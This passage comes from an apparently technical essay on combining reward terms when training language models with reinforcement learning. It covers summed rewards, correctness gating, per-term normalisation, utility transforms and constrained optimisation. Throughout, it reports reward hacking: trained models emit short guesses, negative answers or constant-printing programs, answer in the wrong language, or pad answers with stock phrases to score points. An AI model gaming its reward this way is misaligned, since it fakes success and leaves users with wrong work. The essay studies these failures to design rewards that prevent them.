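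Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. If only correctness matters, it does whenever $s$ is above zero. If the designer values correctness at $w_P$ and brevity at $w_A$, going for correctness is worth $(1-q)(s\,w_P - w_A)$ more than a short guess, so the outcome is a hack only if $s\,w_P > w_A$. With $w_P = 0.9$ and $w_A = 0.1$, the true objective in the main example rises towards 0.83 and then falls to 0.19. But on a problem where $s$ is below $1/9$, the same designer should prefer a short guess.

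### A correlation check would pass

At the starting point of the example, the chance of a correct response is $0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.91 = 0.4145$, and the chance of a brief one is $0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.095$. Both happen together with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, counting the half of responses that don't give up. So

$$\mathrm{Cov} = 0.05 - 0.4145 \times 0.095 = 0.0106$$

and the correlation is about 0.07. Most developers would call these terms unrelated, and the sign would if anything reassure them.

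Repeating the check later would help only if it were done at the right time. When the policy aims for brevity half the time and correctness the other half, the correlation between the two terms is −0.71. When it always aims for brevity, every response earns the brevity point, so the covariance is zero. A developer who measured covariance only before and after training would get a value near zero both times.

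Training on brevity alone would still expose the problem, because that run also ends with the policy always choosing brevity, and correctness drops from 41% to 10%. The theorem shows that adding correctness to the sum does not make a term with a known weakness safe.

### The training runs

Li and colleagues trained models on four pairs of terms. Correctness was always the primary term, and every auxiliary term was pass/fail:

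- **Brief:** a mathematics answer under 200 tokens.
- **Negative:** a final answer below zero, which imitates a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.
- **Fast:** a program that runs in under 60 milliseconds.
- **No-op:** a program that exits in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the set could do.

The main runs trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps each. The next table gives pass@4 on 1,498 held-out mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer in four tries. The gate in the last row is Li and colleagues' own rule for combining the reward terms.

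| Training reward | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

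When trained on the summed reward, both models eventually averaged nine tokens per answer in the brevity runs and gave negative answers almost every time in the negative runs.

On Qwen3-4B, training on the sum with brevity raised pass@4 from 0.076 to 0.220, so a developer who compared the result only with the starting model would have seen an improvement. Before training, responses averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many of them were probably cut off before reaching an answer, whereas a guess is short enough to finish within the limit.

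Other runs show the effect more clearly. Llama-3.1-8B, tested on easier problems, started with a pass@4 of 0.873, and training on the sum with negative answers reduced it to 0.075. In the programming runs, Qwen3-4B started at 0.459 and fell to 0.350 with the sum that included the speed term and to 0.108 with the sum that included the no-op term. Some of the resulting programs printed a constant without reading their input.

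A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took longer to fail on the negative pair. Its accuracy stayed close to that of its correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 0.044, so an earlier test would have shown no problem. When rewarded for brevity as well as correctness, the model dropped to nine-token answers early on, recovered, and then fluctuated until the end of training. It finished with an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone.

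Adding a brevity term to the reward did not always lead to guessing. Li and colleagues gave the Llama models a limit of 128 tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter one learned to reason within that limit. Its accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.62, down from 0.766 with correctness alone but far above what guessing would achieve. A real language model can find ways to be both brief and correct that the three-action model leaves out because it fixes $q$.

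Adding a third term made the results worse. When Li and colleagues summed rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the Qwen models first became brief and then began giving negative answers as well. The models finished with accuracies of 0.016 and 0.018.

### Smaller weights and the minimum rule

Under the exact policy gradient in the three-action model, reducing the auxiliary term's weight keeps it from taking over training if that weight is less than $s$ times the correctness weight. But $s$ varies from problem to problem, so a single auxiliary weight used for all problems has to be small enough for the hardest one.

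With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the negative-answer term did not take over training of Qwen3-4B, but the brevity term did. Both terms took over on Qwen3-1.7B. When Li and colleagues trained that smaller model with the negative-answer term, nearly all answers ended up negative and accuracy fell to between 0.02 and 0.03 at every auxiliary weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5.

The three-action model doesn't fully explain these failures. Li and colleagues report each trained model's accuracy on a single try and its share of brief answers, which makes it possible to work out what each Qwen3-4B model would earn under another model's reward:

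| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Share brief | Score under the plain sum | Score under 0.9/0.1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Sum | 0.207 | 1.000 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.9/0.1 weights | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| Gate | 0.438 | 0.705 | 1.14 | 0.46 |

Under the plain sum, guessing earns more than any alternative in the table, as the theory predicts. Under the 0.9/0.1 weights, guessing earns much less than the policy from the correctness-only run, so the weighted run settled on a policy that was bad even by its own reward. This failure comes from the training algorithm rather than the objective, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a small weight in any group with no correct response.

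The minimum rule has a similar problem. It gives a reward of 1 only if the response is both correct and brief, so it falls outside the theorem. A wrong guess gets 0, but so does a correct answer of 300 tokens. Before training, only 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's responses were both correct and brief, so the model was almost never rewarded for solving problems. Guessing was an easier way to improve, and the model ended up scoring about 0.21 on this reward. The gate-trained model would have scored 0.33.

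With negative answers, the weighted sum collapsed on the smaller model but not on the larger one. The minimum rule collapsed on the larger model and learned, but slowly, on the smaller one.

Li and colleagues also ran several more elaborate methods, including one that normalises each term separately. With brevity on the Qwen models, these all gave results close to those of the plain sum. One method adjusts the brevity weight automatically. Once more than half the responses were brief, that weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B still finished with responses of nine tokens and a pass@4 of 0.222. GRPO only compares responses that the model writes, so once a model has stopped writing out solutions, training may never reinforce them again.

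Adding a KL penalty did not make the summed reward work either. Both models still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 and barely learned anything with a coefficient of 1.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, picks one term as the anchor and pays for the others only when a response satisfies it. With correctness as the anchor, the reward is

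$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \cdot \frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{brief}}}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the brevity bonus. For $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. (A plain product of the two terms would pay nothing for the long correct answer, exactly like the minimum.)

With the gate, the rewards for the four responses to the remainder problem become 0.5 for the 205-token solution, 0 for the 8-token guess, 1 for the short solution and 0 for the rambling failure. The advantages are +0.30, −0.90, +1.51 and −0.90. Under the sum, the first two advantages were both zero. Now the long solution gets some credit, and the guess is penalized as heavily as the failure. The short solution still ranks highest.

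A second theorem covers this rule in the three-action model. If $s > 0$ and $q < 1$, GRPO's average dynamics drive the probability of going for correctness to 1 for any $\lambda > 0$ and any starting policy with finite logits. A wrong response always earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. Going for correctness earns $(1-q)s/(1+\lambda)$ more on average than going for brevity.

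The theorem assumes that an attempt at correctness produces a short right answer just as often as a guess does. Suppose instead that careful answers are always long and are right with probability $c$, while guesses are right with probability $g$. Careful answers earn $c/(1+\lambda)$ on average and guesses earn $g$, so guessing wins whenever $g > c/(1+\lambda)$. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so with $\lambda = 1$, careful answers have to be right more than half the time to earn more on average.

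The gate still did well in the experiments. On Qwen3-4B with brevity, its pass@4 was 0.581, compared with 0.634 for correctness alone and 0.220 for the sum, and its responses were 44% shorter than those from the correctness-only run. With negative answers, it came within about a point of correctness alone on both Qwen models. It also matched or nearly matched correctness alone on the programming pairs, and its programs ran somewhat faster when the reward included speed. As $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone.

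Even with the gate, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were short and wrong after training with $\lambda = 1$, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. The gate gives such responses no reward. They are probably common because the model has to set a response's length before it can predict whether the answer will be right, so the habit of writing short responses, which is rewarded on easier problems, carries over to harder ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with gated brevity was 0.627, well below the 0.766 from correctness alone and only slightly better than with the sum.

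### Choosing the anchor

The gate is only as good as its anchor. Li and colleagues choose it by running 300 steps of training on each term alone and measuring how far each of these runs moves the model:

$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{\text{average response length under } \pi_k}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy from the single-term run on term $k$. The term with the smallest drift becomes the anchor, and the real training starts again from the reference policy. The reasoning is that an exploit is usually something the model almost never did before. A run that discovers one makes a very rare response common, which greatly increases this kind of KL divergence.

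Averaging the divergence over the reference policy's responses, rather than the trained policy's, would miss most exploits. If 5% of responses are replaced by entirely new ones, the divergence measured this way rises by at most $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05, however strange the new responses are. On Qwen3-4B it was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so using it would have made brevity the anchor.

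With the direction Li and colleagues recommend, correctness was selected every time, and the auxiliary terms drifted between 2.8 and 23 times as far as it did. But as they acknowledge, low drift doesn't prove that a term is aligned with the true objective. A term that gives every response the same score causes no drift, so it would always be selected. A term that rewards a bad habit the model already has, such as flattery, could also be selected, because the model would hardly need to change.

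The three-action model shows the same weakness. If training on a single term continues until the policy always chooses one action, the policy drifts by $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ of that action, which is 3.0 for brevity and 0.8 for correctness in the main example. Swapping the two starting probabilities makes brevity the anchor, because the method selects the term whose most rewarded behaviour is already most likely under the reference policy.

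The method also assumes that one term deserves priority over the rest. That suits mathematics, where a wrong answer has little value at any length, but the choice of anchor is less clear for a medical assistant that has to be accurate, kind and cautious. Li and colleagues built their auxiliary terms to be easy to exploit, so the runs are better evidence that takeover can happen than of how often it happens with ordinary recipes.

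### A search agent with five terms

One example from outside the laboratory comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*. It gives the training record of the tool-using agent whose reward terms all counted whether or not the answer was right. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reward was

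$$R = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{action}$$

where $F_1$ measures the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one. Grounding rewards answers that draw on the retrieved text. The three penalties are for using too many tool calls, repeating searches, and writing malformed calls.

At step 500, the agent matched the correct answer exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when responses grew long enough to hit the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

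Verma describes the agent as busy and good at looking thorough. But by step 1,000 it was making only about one query per question, which suggests instead that it had learned to avoid the penalties. Either way, it had found an easier way to earn points than answering correctly.

Verma's fix is also a gate. It keeps $F_1$ as it is and multiplies the other four terms by a number that depends on it:

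$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big[w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{action}\big]$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an $F_1$ of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma prefers this to a gate that is simply open or shut because it gives partly right answers some reason to be well grounded.

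Gating penalties is riskier than gating bonuses because a completely wrong answer then receives no penalty. On a question the agent has no chance of answering, nothing discourages it from searching forever or writing malformed calls. In a later design for a web-browsing agent, Verma avoids this by always applying the safety, format and repetition terms and gating only extras such as efficiency. The size of the gated penalties must also be limited. The multiplier's slope reaches 0.93 at $F_1 = 1$, so if the bracket falls below about −1.08, a slightly better answer can earn a lower reward.

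The evidence for the gate is weaker than the argument for it. In the ablations, Verma lists the run without a gate as surviving but doing worse, which is milder than the breakdown in the original run. Other parts of the training recipe also changed, so the gate may not account for the whole difference. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not explained this gap, which is larger than the 6.9-point drop that revealed the hack.

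The ablations suggest that deleting the extra terms would not have solved the problem. A run on $F_1$ alone made far too many tool calls and then collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Li and colleagues' correctness-only runs had no such trouble, but their models only had to write an answer, while Verma's also had to learn when to search.

### When almost nothing is correct

Both gates work only if the model is sometimes right. If every response to a prompt is wrong, every reward is zero under Li and colleagues' gate and close to zero under Verma's, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For such cases, Verma recommends starting with supervised examples, partial credit or easier problems.

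*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models that write code by diffusion, filling in a masked program over several passes instead of from left to right. In one run with ten sampled programs per prompt, the format reward, which checks only that there is some code to extract, quickly rose to nearly 1, while the unit-test reward stayed near zero.

A different mechanism is probably at work here, although the curves look like a takeover. A program that passes its tests must have extractable code, so aiming for correctness never means giving up the format point, whereas working through a long problem does mean giving up the brevity point. In the three-action model, a failed attempt at correctness earns nothing, but here a failed program usually still earns the format point. Once every program earns the format point and fails the unit tests, neither term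 provides any further training signal.

Training on the easy terms alone gave uneven results. Ouyang and colleagues count a problem as solved only if three separately sampled programs all pass. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of harder problems, a model called DiffuCoder scored 7.3% when rewarded for code that parses and 14.9% when trained on unit tests. A second model, Dream-Coder, scored higher with the parsing reward (7.7%) than with unit tests (3.6%). For DiffuCoder, the most reliable replacement for unit tests was a score from a program that inspects code for likely defects without running it. This raised the result on HumanEval, an easier benchmark, from 53.9% to 67.1%, but the result on LiveCodeBench only from 14.9% to 15.5%.

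Composite rewards helped most when the model trained on problems of medium difficulty, where it presumably passed the tests often enough to learn from them. The model trained on these problems with the best composite scored 16.2% on LiveCodeBench. When the model trained on the hardest problems, composites did not consistently improve its LiveCodeBench score, and some made its programs much longer without making them more accurate.

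## How weights, normalisation and transforms tie terms together

Qwen3-4B still guessed in Li and colleagues' runs when brevity had a weight of only 0.1, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division makes each term's influence depend on how much the other terms vary, even if the terms are statistically independent.

Let $s_k$ be the standard deviation of term $k$ within a group, and let $Z_{ik}$ be response $i$'s score on that term, measured in standard deviations from the group mean. The GRPO advantage for a weighted sum is then

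$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k s_k}{s_r}\, Z_{ik}, \qquad s_r^2 = \sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2 \;\text{ if the terms are uncorrelated}$$

The fraction $w_k s_k/s_r$ is the term's effective weight, the amount that a gain of one standard deviation adds to the advantage.

Suppose two independent terms each have a weight of 1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5025, and dividing by it gives the terms effective weights of 0.995 and 0.10. If the first term's standard deviation falls to 0.01, as it might once nearly every response earns full marks on it, the sum's standard deviation drops to 0.051. The second term's effective weight then rises about tenfold, to 0.98, although the term itself has not changed. Without the division, a gain of one standard deviation on the second term would add 0.05 to the reward in both cases.

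*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result: when groups are large and the terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum.

A minor term can therefore look harmless for most of a run and then dominate once the policy has little left to learn from the main term. Training on the minor term alone won't reproduce this timing, because a lone term has an effective weight of 1 from the start. In a composite, effective weights can't exceed 1 if the terms are uncorrelated, but they can if the terms conflict. If two terms have equal spreads and a correlation of −0.9, their sum varies so little that both effective weights are 2.24. A response one standard deviation above average on both terms then gets an advantage of 4.5, compared with 1.4 if the terms were uncorrelated.

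### Erased weights

Suppose the reward is 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for brevity, and all four responses in a group are wrong but one is short. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043, so the short response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If brevity had a weight of 1, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1 and the advantages would be the same, so the weight on brevity has no effect in this group.

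Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe under GRPO if the training set includes hard prompts. A model that is right on 10% of its tries at a problem produces a group of eight with no correct answer 43% of the time, and one that is right on 1% of its tries does so 92% of the time. (The weight also vanishes when every response is correct, but there the designer probably does want the shorter answer to win.)

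The obvious repair is to drop the division. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project that trains models to write faster code for AMD's graphics processors, gives a reward of 0.4 for code that compiles, 1 for correct output and up to 1.5 for speed. Early in training, most attempts receive either 0 or 0.4. When the spread in a group was small but not zero, dividing by it turned minor differences into large, unstable gradients. This made training collapse, and removing the division solved the problem.

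Removing the division doesn't always help, though. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call tools, with a correctness term that runs from −3 to 3 and a format term that is 0 or 1. The trained model used the right format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, although accuracy was almost the same. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that when responses in a group tie on correctness, the division scales up their format differences to match the differences in other groups. Without it, those groups have little influence on training compared with groups in which correctness varies by several points.

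### Normalising each term before adding

MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO) changes the order of operations. For each term, it subtracts the group mean and divides by that term's own standard deviation, and only then adds the terms together:

$$A_i^{\text{MO}} = \sum_k \frac{R_{ik}-\bar R_k}{s_k} = \sum_k Z_{ik}$$

Ichihara and colleagues illustrate this with three responses scored on two terms. (The GRPO advantages printed in their paper do not follow from its rewards. The table has recalculated ones.)

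| Response | Term 1 | Term 2 | Sum | GRPO advantage | Term 1 normalised | Term 2 normalised | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −1.26 | −1.22 | +0.93 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 | +0.07 | 0 | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +1.19 | +1.22 | −1.39 | −0.16 |

GRPO favours C, which has the best score on the term that varies most. MO-GRPO favours B, which scores fairly well on both. B is better only if a gain of 0.08 on term 2 is worth more than a gain of 0.40 on term 1. MO-GRPO weights the two terms by the spread of scores in one group of responses, so it could weigh the same two gains differently on another prompt.

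GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) also begins by normalising each term within its group. The developer can then weight the terms before adding them. A final step subtracts the mean of the resulting advantages over the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds terms, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it. The normalised scores average zero in every group, so the batch mean is also zero, and with equal weights the final step only divides all of MO-GRPO's advantages by the same number. Hu and colleagues show that their correlation-based method can replace this step, but they claim only that the two are compatible, not that the combination always does better.

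Applying the weights after normalisation mostly preserves their effect in groups with no correct answer, where correctness contributes nothing and brevity contributes 0.1 times its normalised score. But dividing by the batch standard deviation can inflate brevity's contribution again. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and varies in only a fraction $f$ of the groups, while brevity varies in all of them and is uncorrelated with correctness. The batch standard deviation is then $\sqrt{f+0.01}$, so a one-deviation gain on brevity contributes 0.14 if $f$ is one half, 0.41 if $f$ is 5%, and 1 if no group in the batch has a correct answer.

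Liu and colleagues' main argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. With two responses and two pass/fail terms, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the better response wins by one point or two, whereas GDPO doubles them if it wins on both terms. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, similarly argues that GRPO treats responses with equal totals alike, while normalising the terms separately can tell them apart. That helps only if the designer values something other than the weighted sum. Otherwise, two responses with the same total should get the same advantage.

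### Where separate normalisation helps

Ichihara and colleagues' clearest results come from training three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. The reward had one term for accuracy (BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference) and one for how easy the Japanese is to read. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model gained readability partly by answering in English, which the readability formula scored as very easy Japanese.

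With MO-GRPO, the same model scored 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to those of the untrained model 68.8% of the time, and the GRPO model's 35.6% of the time. In a Chinese version of the experiment, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Dropping the division did not help, as expected, because a term with a larger spread still dominates an ordinary sum; 70.7% of outputs were not in Chinese.

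Some of the judge's verdicts are harder to interpret. A Qwen model trained with MO-GRPO beat the untrained model 88.8% of the time on Japanese for reasons that neither reward term measured, since its readability had risen by only 0.01 and its accuracy score had not changed.

Other groups have found similar benefits when the terms have very different scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains models without known answers, using two reward terms, one for how much a model's responses agree with each other and one for how certain the model is. Adding the terms before normalising made certainty dominate the gradient by about a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trains an image generator on faithfulness to the prompt and on human preference. Training on either term alone lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both, and raised faithfulness more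 than training on faithfulness alone. So single-term runs can also make a composite look worse than it is.

### Equal influence is not priority

In the remainder problem's group of four, half the responses are correct and half are brief, so both terms have the same spread. MO-GRPO gives the long solution and the guess an advantage of 0, the short solution +2 and the rambling failure −2. Apart from scale, these match GRPO's advantages for the plain sum. The 8-token guess still isn't penalised, and MO-GRPO collapsed in Li and colleagues' tests.

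Equal influence also gets less attractive as the number of terms grows. Ichihara and colleagues prove that each of $K$ uncorrelated terms has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage. The correlation for correctness is therefore 0.71 with one auxiliary term, 0.45 with four and 0.32 with nine.

If the auxiliary terms are correlated with one another, the reward terms don't even have equal influence on the advantage. Suppose correctness is uncorrelated with four style terms, and each pair of style terms has a correlation of 0.5. By the general version of the theorem, each style term then has a correlation of 0.75 with the advantage, while correctness has a correlation of 0.30. A developer who splits one preference into four similar terms has, in effect, quadrupled its weight.

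*What Broke & Why* reports that normalising each reward term separately in Verma's search agent gave a penalty for repeated searches as much influence as correctness, and the model stopped prioritising correct answers. The book calls equalising the terms "the opposite of what you want".

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their GDPO experiments on mathematics, where they rewarded correct answers and responses under 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the GDPO model finished at 29.4% and the GRPO model at 23.1%. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO made its answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

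Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on the length term for a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect on AIME. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The next table shows the AIME results.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
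|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length term | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length term | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of separate normalisation and a gate beat the starting model. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weight had more predictable effects after they added the gate.

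*PAPO* (2026) builds the priority into the normalisation. It normalises correctness over the whole group, but normalises a rubric score for the reasoning only among the correct responses. If brevity replaced the rubric in the remainder problem, the long solution would get 0, the guess −1, the short solution +2 and the rambling failure −1, so a wrong answer would gain nothing by being brief. However, the method inflates small differences among correct responses. If a group has only two, with rubric scores of 0.80 and 0.81, normalisation turns those scores into −1 and +1.

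### What no fixed weights can select

A weighted sum can fail for reasons unrelated to normalisation. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two terms, and the designer wants the balanced one. With non-negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, not both zero, the balanced response earns $0.4(w_1+w_2)$. The better of the other two earns the larger weight, which is at least $0.5(w_1+w_2)$, so the balanced response never wins.

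Vamplew and co-authors pointed out this limit in reinforcement learning in 2008. It is the reverse of the headache example, where a harmful compromise beat the specialists. In both cases, the sum does not measure whether the compromise is good.

The limit matters only if the designer cares about balance within each response. A policy that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages 0.5 on both terms, which is higher than 0.4. That policy is better for a designer with additively independent values, but much worse for one who wants every answer to be at least somewhat accurate and somewhat kind, and no tuning of the weights will help.

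### Bending each term before adding

A designer can favour balance by applying a concave function to each score before adding, so that raising a low score adds more to the reward than raising a high score by the same amount. With square roots, the balanced response earns $2\sqrt{0.4} = 1.26$ and the specialists earn 1 each.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a utility function that always rises but flattens out, with an infinite slope at zero. (Bread is worth a great deal to someone starving and almost nothing to someone with a warehouse full of it.) Their transform has a threshold $\tau$, a penalty factor $b$ for scores below it, and a parameter that controls how quickly the curve flattens above it. With the settings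 they chose, it is

$$T(r) = \begin{cases}\ln(1+r) & r>0\\ 2r & r\le 0\end{cases}$$

They applied it to a harmlessness score and added an unmodified helpfulness score. Under the plain sum, a response that scores −2 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness ties with one that scores 1 on both. After the transform, the first response totals 0 and the second 1.69. But the slope below the threshold is finite, at 2, so enough helpfulness can still offset any amount of harm. For example, a harmlessness score of −3 becomes −6, and a helpfulness score of 7 brings the total to 1.

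They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each reward, and a larger Gemma model compared the results. On harmlessness, the model trained with the transform won about 34% of comparisons, lost about 11% and tied 55%, which is a 75% win rate when ties are excluded. On helpfulness, the two models were close to even. The model trained on the plain sum had learned to score well on both reward models at once by adding stock phrases. For example, its answer to a question about hot dog toppings included a smiley face, followed by a notice that it was not a doctor.

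The ablations cast doubt on the economic explanation. With the double penalty but no flattening, the model was slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful, so most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty. Flattening without the extra penalty produced an extremely evasive model that won only 7% of the decided comparisons on helpfulness. This is odd because this version never rewards a gain in harmlessness more than the plain sum does. The result may be due more to how sensitive the training was than to the transform.

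An older transform has a more definite interpretation. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Zihao Wang and co-authors subtract a reference score for the prompt from each reward model's score and add up the logarithms of the sigmoids:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(R_k(x,y) - R_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

For reward models fitted to human comparisons, $\sigma(R_k - R_k^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to one with the reference score. We can read this as the probability that the response is "good" on property $k$. $R$ sums the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is the log-probability that the response is good on every property, provided the verdicts are independent. With $\beta = 1$, the KL-regularised optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times the probability that $y$ is good on every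 property. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution we would get by sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the responses that are good on every property.

The formula assumes that the verdicts on a single response are independent, which zero covariance across responses doesn't guarantee. Suppose a response has an 80% chance of being good on each of two properties. The formula multiplies these to get a 64% chance of being good on both. If both verdicts depend on the same fact, the true figure is 80%, and if they fail in different cases, it can be as low as 60%. Three near-copies of one reward model would lower the formula's figure to 51%, although they measure only one property. The transform's main practical effect is to favour balance, which doesn't depend on the independence assumption. After the transform, gaps of +3 and −3 from the reference total −3.10, while two gaps of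 zero total −1.39.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer their own version because its threshold doesn't vary with the prompt, but their reported comparisons are with the plain sum. Li and colleagues' main comparisons leave out both transforms. Neither transform could have helped with pass/fail terms, because a term that is only ever 0 or 1 has only two transformed values, so any curve just gives it a new weight (plus a constant). Transforming correctness and brevity separately cannot reproduce the effect of a gate.

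### Constraints with adjustable weights

Instead of choosing weights, a designer can set limits and let training find the weights. The main reward is $R$, each cost $C_k$ has a limit $d_k$, and training looks for

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

Each Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises while the policy exceeds the corresponding limit and falls once the policy complies. The reward is therefore a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

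*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) brought this approach to language models by maximising a reward for helpfulness subject to limits on a separate safety cost. The method predates GRPO, and adapting it to GRPO has not been straightforward. A Lagrangian rule was among those that collapsed in Li and colleagues' experiments.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) attribute one problem to the group standard deviation. If the developer combines the reward and costs before normalising, the effective multiplier becomes $\lambda_k s_k/s_r$, so a small multiplier can have a large effect and a large one almost none. They therefore normalise each component first, as in MO-GRPO, and then apply the multipliers.

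They also claim that the shared denominator makes each multiplier alter the relative weighting of all the other components, but this happens only when training averages over groups with different denominators. Within one group, the denominator divides every component by the same number, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction.

In a small grid world with lava tiles and a battery to keep charged, the designers allowed each kind of violation 1% of the time. Normalising last drove both rates to nearly zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, while normalising first let the agent use its allowance. In a driving simulation, normalising first scored 0.774 overall on real scenes, and normalising last scored 0.743. Training directly on the benchmark score, which drops to zero if the car breaks any hard rule, gave 0.612, below the model's starting score of 0.651. The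 constrained runs still missed the 99% compliance target on these test scenes.

For grade-school mathematics, Girgis and colleagues made shortness the main reward and turned correctness, format and integer answers into constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 88.7% right in 257 tokens on average, while GDPO got 76.8% in 127 tokens. An older algorithm with a learned value function and the same kind of multipliers got 89.1% in 328 tokens, so GRPO was not essential to the result. The comparison with GDPO partly reflects different priorities, because making correctness a constraint gives it higher priority.

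A limit on a term's average score still allows individual responses to score badly on that term. In the three-response example, suppose the designer maximises the first term and requires the second to average at least 0.4. The best policy gives (1, 0) 60% of the time and (0, 1) 40% of the time, and never gives the balanced response. To get that response, the designer has to penalise each response that falls below 0.4 on either term. Girgis and colleagues' costs have this form, counting a violation as 1 and anything else as 0. Because the step from score to violation is non-linear, it can favour the balanced response, which no choice of weights could do.

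### Explicit penalties

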